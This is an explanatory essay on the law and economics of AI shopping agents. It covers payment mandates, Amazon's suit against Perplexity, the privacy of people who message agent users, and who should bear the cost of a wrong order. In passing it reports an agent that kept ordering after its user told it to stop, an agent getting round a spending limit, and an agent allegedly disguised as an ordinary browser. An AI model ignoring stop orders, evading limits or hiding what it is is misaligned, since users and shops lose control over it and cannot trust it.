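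The card networks have their own schemes. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop can check that Visa has approved the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute card number that works only within set limits. American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa also worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Wallet, where the user approves each purchase.

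| Record | What it shows | Who can check it | What it would prove about the trays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart mandate | Items and price, signed by user and shop | Shop and payment companies | That she approved 100, if she signed for 100 |
| Intent mandate | Limits she signed in advance | Shop and payment companies | Whether the order was within her limits |
| Payment mandate | That an agent took part, and whether she was present | Card network and bank | Little about the quantity |
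| Visa's signed request | Which approved agent visited the shop | Shop | Nothing about the quantity |
| Mastercard's agent number | Which agent may charge the card, within what limits | Card network and bank | Whether the payment was within the limits |
| ChatGPT Wallet approval | The purchase she approved | OpenAI, and presumably the card network | That she approved 100, if the screen showed 100 |

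A signed mandate can also work against the user. Google's intent mandate includes the agent's plain-language account of what the user asked for. If the caterer's agent misunderstood her and wrote "100 trays", and she signed without reading it, the mandate is strong evidence that she authorised 100.

These records alone don't determine who pays. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, but the use counts as unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. If she disputes the charge, she therefore faces the same questions of agency law again. If she gave the agent access to her card, her bank may well decide that the agent had authority, and a supplier that delivers exactly 100 trays has filled the order as written. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement of Wallet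 how disputes will work.

Payment and contract are also separate. Suppose the caterer's intent mandate has a limit of $700, so the payment system refuses to pay $6,000. She keeps her money for now, but her agent has still written "Agreed", and the supplier can send an invoice. The mandate protects her better if the supplier's software has to check it before accepting an order, because a supplier that knows the order exceeds her limit can't claim to have believed she authorised it. Revealing the limit would weaken her bargaining position, so the check should come after the agents have settled the terms and should return only "within authority" or "not within authority".

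### Whether a shop may refuse an agent

Some shops refuse to deal with customers' agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 that Perplexity's agents may not covertly enter the store, according to Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

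Amazon had a promising precedent for its case against Perplexity. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could shut out another company even though users had given that company their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

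The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the user accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Comet runs on the user's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but on the evidence before the court those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith added that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. He treated *Power Ventures* as a poor match because the court there had assumed access without discussing it.

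Amazon lost its US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools in what The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

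The ruling may not cover the newer personal agents. Dots browse on a computer in OpenAI's cloud, and Duet uses a browser on a virtual machine in the cloud, as The Indian Express reports. In both cases, the computer that contacts the shop isn't the user's, which looks more like *Power Ventures*. The court also expressly left open cases in which the provider controls the agent so closely that the provider itself gains entry.

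Amazon is now testing these limits. On 21 September, Constantin (2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*) reported that Amazon had blocked Meta's agent and filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. At a November hearing, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

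Even where the August ruling applies, a user's permission to act for her doesn't entitle an agent to use a shop that refuses it. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon could forbid agents in its contract with the caterer and close her account if she used one. It can also try to block agents by technical means, as it did with Muse.

It is harder to say whether shops *should* refuse agents. Amazon cites privacy and security. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, since only one example involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity says the real reason is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's adverts. Losing advertising income is a real cost, and not only to Amazon. Digital Content Next, a group of news publishers that supports Amazon, told the court that publishers can't measure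 their audiences if they can't tell agents from human subscribers, and that the news site Salon lost an advertiser over non-human visitors. But customers have no duty to look at adverts when they shop in person, and it isn't clear why they would have one when they shop online.

The case against disguise is stronger, because a shop can't refuse a visitor it can't recognise, and it can't trace a faulty order to an agent that passed as a person. Amazon alleges that Perplexity made its agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser, though the parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself. Agents should say what they are, even though some shops will then turn them away for purely commercial reasons. A small shop that does so mostly loses business to its competitors, but a dominant one that admits only its own agent could decide which products customers hear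 about. Competition law suits that problem better than a law against hacking.

### People who write to the user

When a client emails a caterer who uses an AI agent, the agent reads her message, and its provider may store the message or use it to train a model, even though she hasn't agreed to this. The caterer can't consent on her behalf, just as the caterer can't consent to sharing another customer's phone number.

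The Insider reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the social network X in Europe, got X to stop training AI on other people's data collected by X's agent, Grok Bot. The data included things people send to a user of the agent, such as holiday photos sent to a friend who has connected it to his messages. The people in those photos hadn't accepted X's terms, even if the friend had.

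The action concerned training, so it doesn't forbid an agent from reading incoming mail. A ban on reading would go too far, since spam filters have read strangers' messages for decades and few senders mind. People who email a caterer expect her to use ordinary tools to handle their booking, but they don't expect a company they have never dealt with to keep their words for its own purposes. A provider could respect those expectations by using a stranger's message only for the user's task and deleting its copy afterwards.

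European data protection law supports this distinction to some extent. It exempts purely personal activities, so a private person who has an agent summarise a friend's letter is probably not breaking it. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent, or the caterer when she handles clients' mail for her business. Both need a legal basis for using the client's data. The caterer can probably rely on her legitimate interest in answering enquiries, but an AI company would find it harder to justify training a model on news about a stranger's health.

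Some messages call for more care. The Meta employee's sister, whose Signal message Muse noticed, had chosen an encrypted app to keep others from reading what she wrote. An agent could leave such messages alone unless the user asks about them, but the sender has no way of knowing whether it does.

### Testing "my agent did it"

Suppose the caterer tells the supplier, "I didn't order 100 trays, my agent did." Her excuse depends on her not having chosen the order, and on her having been unable to foresee or prevent it.

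The caterer didn't choose to order 100 trays, so she wasn't lying to the supplier or trying to cheat it. That matters for blame, but people often answer for acts they didn't choose. An employer pays when a delivery driver backs into a customer's fence, because the driver was doing the employer's work. Similarly, the caterer chose to have software do her ordering, and she benefits when it goes well.

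Even a very accurate agent is likely to make a few mistakes a year, so she could have foreseen that some would happen, though not this particular one. Businesses routinely plan for losses they can't predict individually. The premise would be true if the agent had done something of a kind nobody had seen before.

She could have prevented it if her agent had a spending limit and she left it off, but largely could not if the product had no such limit or the agent got round the one she set. Yue has a better case than most, since she had told her agent to wait and then ordered it several times to stop. Robb's case is weaker on this point because he had turned off a check that would have protected him.

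Even if all three premises were true, the excuse would only clear the caterer of blame. It wouldn't show that the supplier should pay, because the supplier did nothing wrong either. When neither party is at fault, the law has to decide who bears the loss on some other basis. The excuse works better between friends, where usually only an apology is at stake. But a friend who hears it every week may reasonably conclude that the user could have changed the settings by now.

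### Who should bear the loss

Economists who study law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent mistakes. Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Suppose the caterer keeps all 100 trays and resells the 90 she doesn't need at $40 each. She loses $20 on each, or $1,800. If one order in 1,000 goes wrong in this way, the expected loss is $1.80 an order. Each party could reduce it:

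| Who acts | What they do | Cost per order | Share of errors caught | Loss prevented per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Reads every order before it goes out | 25¢ | 60% | $1.08 |
| Supplier | Queries orders far above a customer's usual size | 1¢ | 80% | $1.44 |
| Provider | Has software compare each order with the user's instruction | 2¢ | 90% | $1.62 |

These figures are invented, but the ranking of the costs is plausible, because the user spends half a minute on every order, the supplier queries perhaps one in 100, and the provider spreads the cost of one piece of software over millions. Each precaution looks worthwhile alone. But if the provider and the supplier both act, and their checks miss different errors, the remaining loss is under 4 cents an order, and the user would spend 25 cents to prevent about 2 cents of it. Making the user bear the whole loss would encourage the most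 expensive precaution and give the provider and the supplier little reason to take the cheaper ones.

If the provider had to bear the loss, it would raise prices for everyone, including careful users, or stop its agents from placing large orders. Users who knew the provider would pay might also write careless instructions, or claim after a bad purchase that they had meant something else. A rule could address both of these problems by making the provider pay only when its own log shows that the agent departed from a clear instruction.

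Providers don't currently accept that much responsibility in most cases. Software companies' standard terms commonly cap what they owe a user, often at no more than she has paid them. A new European directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for some kinds of damage without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and the destruction of private data, so it might help someone whose agent wiped her family photos, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money spent on unwanted trays.

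Suppliers can catch obvious errors, but they can do little to spot a mistaken order from a new customer, because they don't know what that customer usually buys. If suppliers had to bear every loss, they might refuse orders from agents or make every buyer phone to confirm, and the savings from using agents would disappear.

An insurer can't check orders, but it can spread a rare large loss over many customers and charge less to those who set spending limits. Insurers disagree about whether they want this business. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for faulty AI tools through insurers at Lloyd's of London, while Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The caterer should find out whether her policy covers an agent's mistakes before she lets one place orders.

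The fairest result for the trays depends on facts that the emails and logs would show. If the supplier knew that she always ordered ten, it should have asked, and it should take back the other 90 at its own expense. If she was a new customer, the supplier was entitled to rely on her agent's "Agreed", and she should pay the supplier. She should then be able to recover her $1,800 from the provider if she had clearly written "ten". If she had written "get us some trays" and set no limit, she should bear the loss. Much of this depends on the log of her instructions to the agent, which may exist only on the provider's servers, so she also needs a right to a copy.
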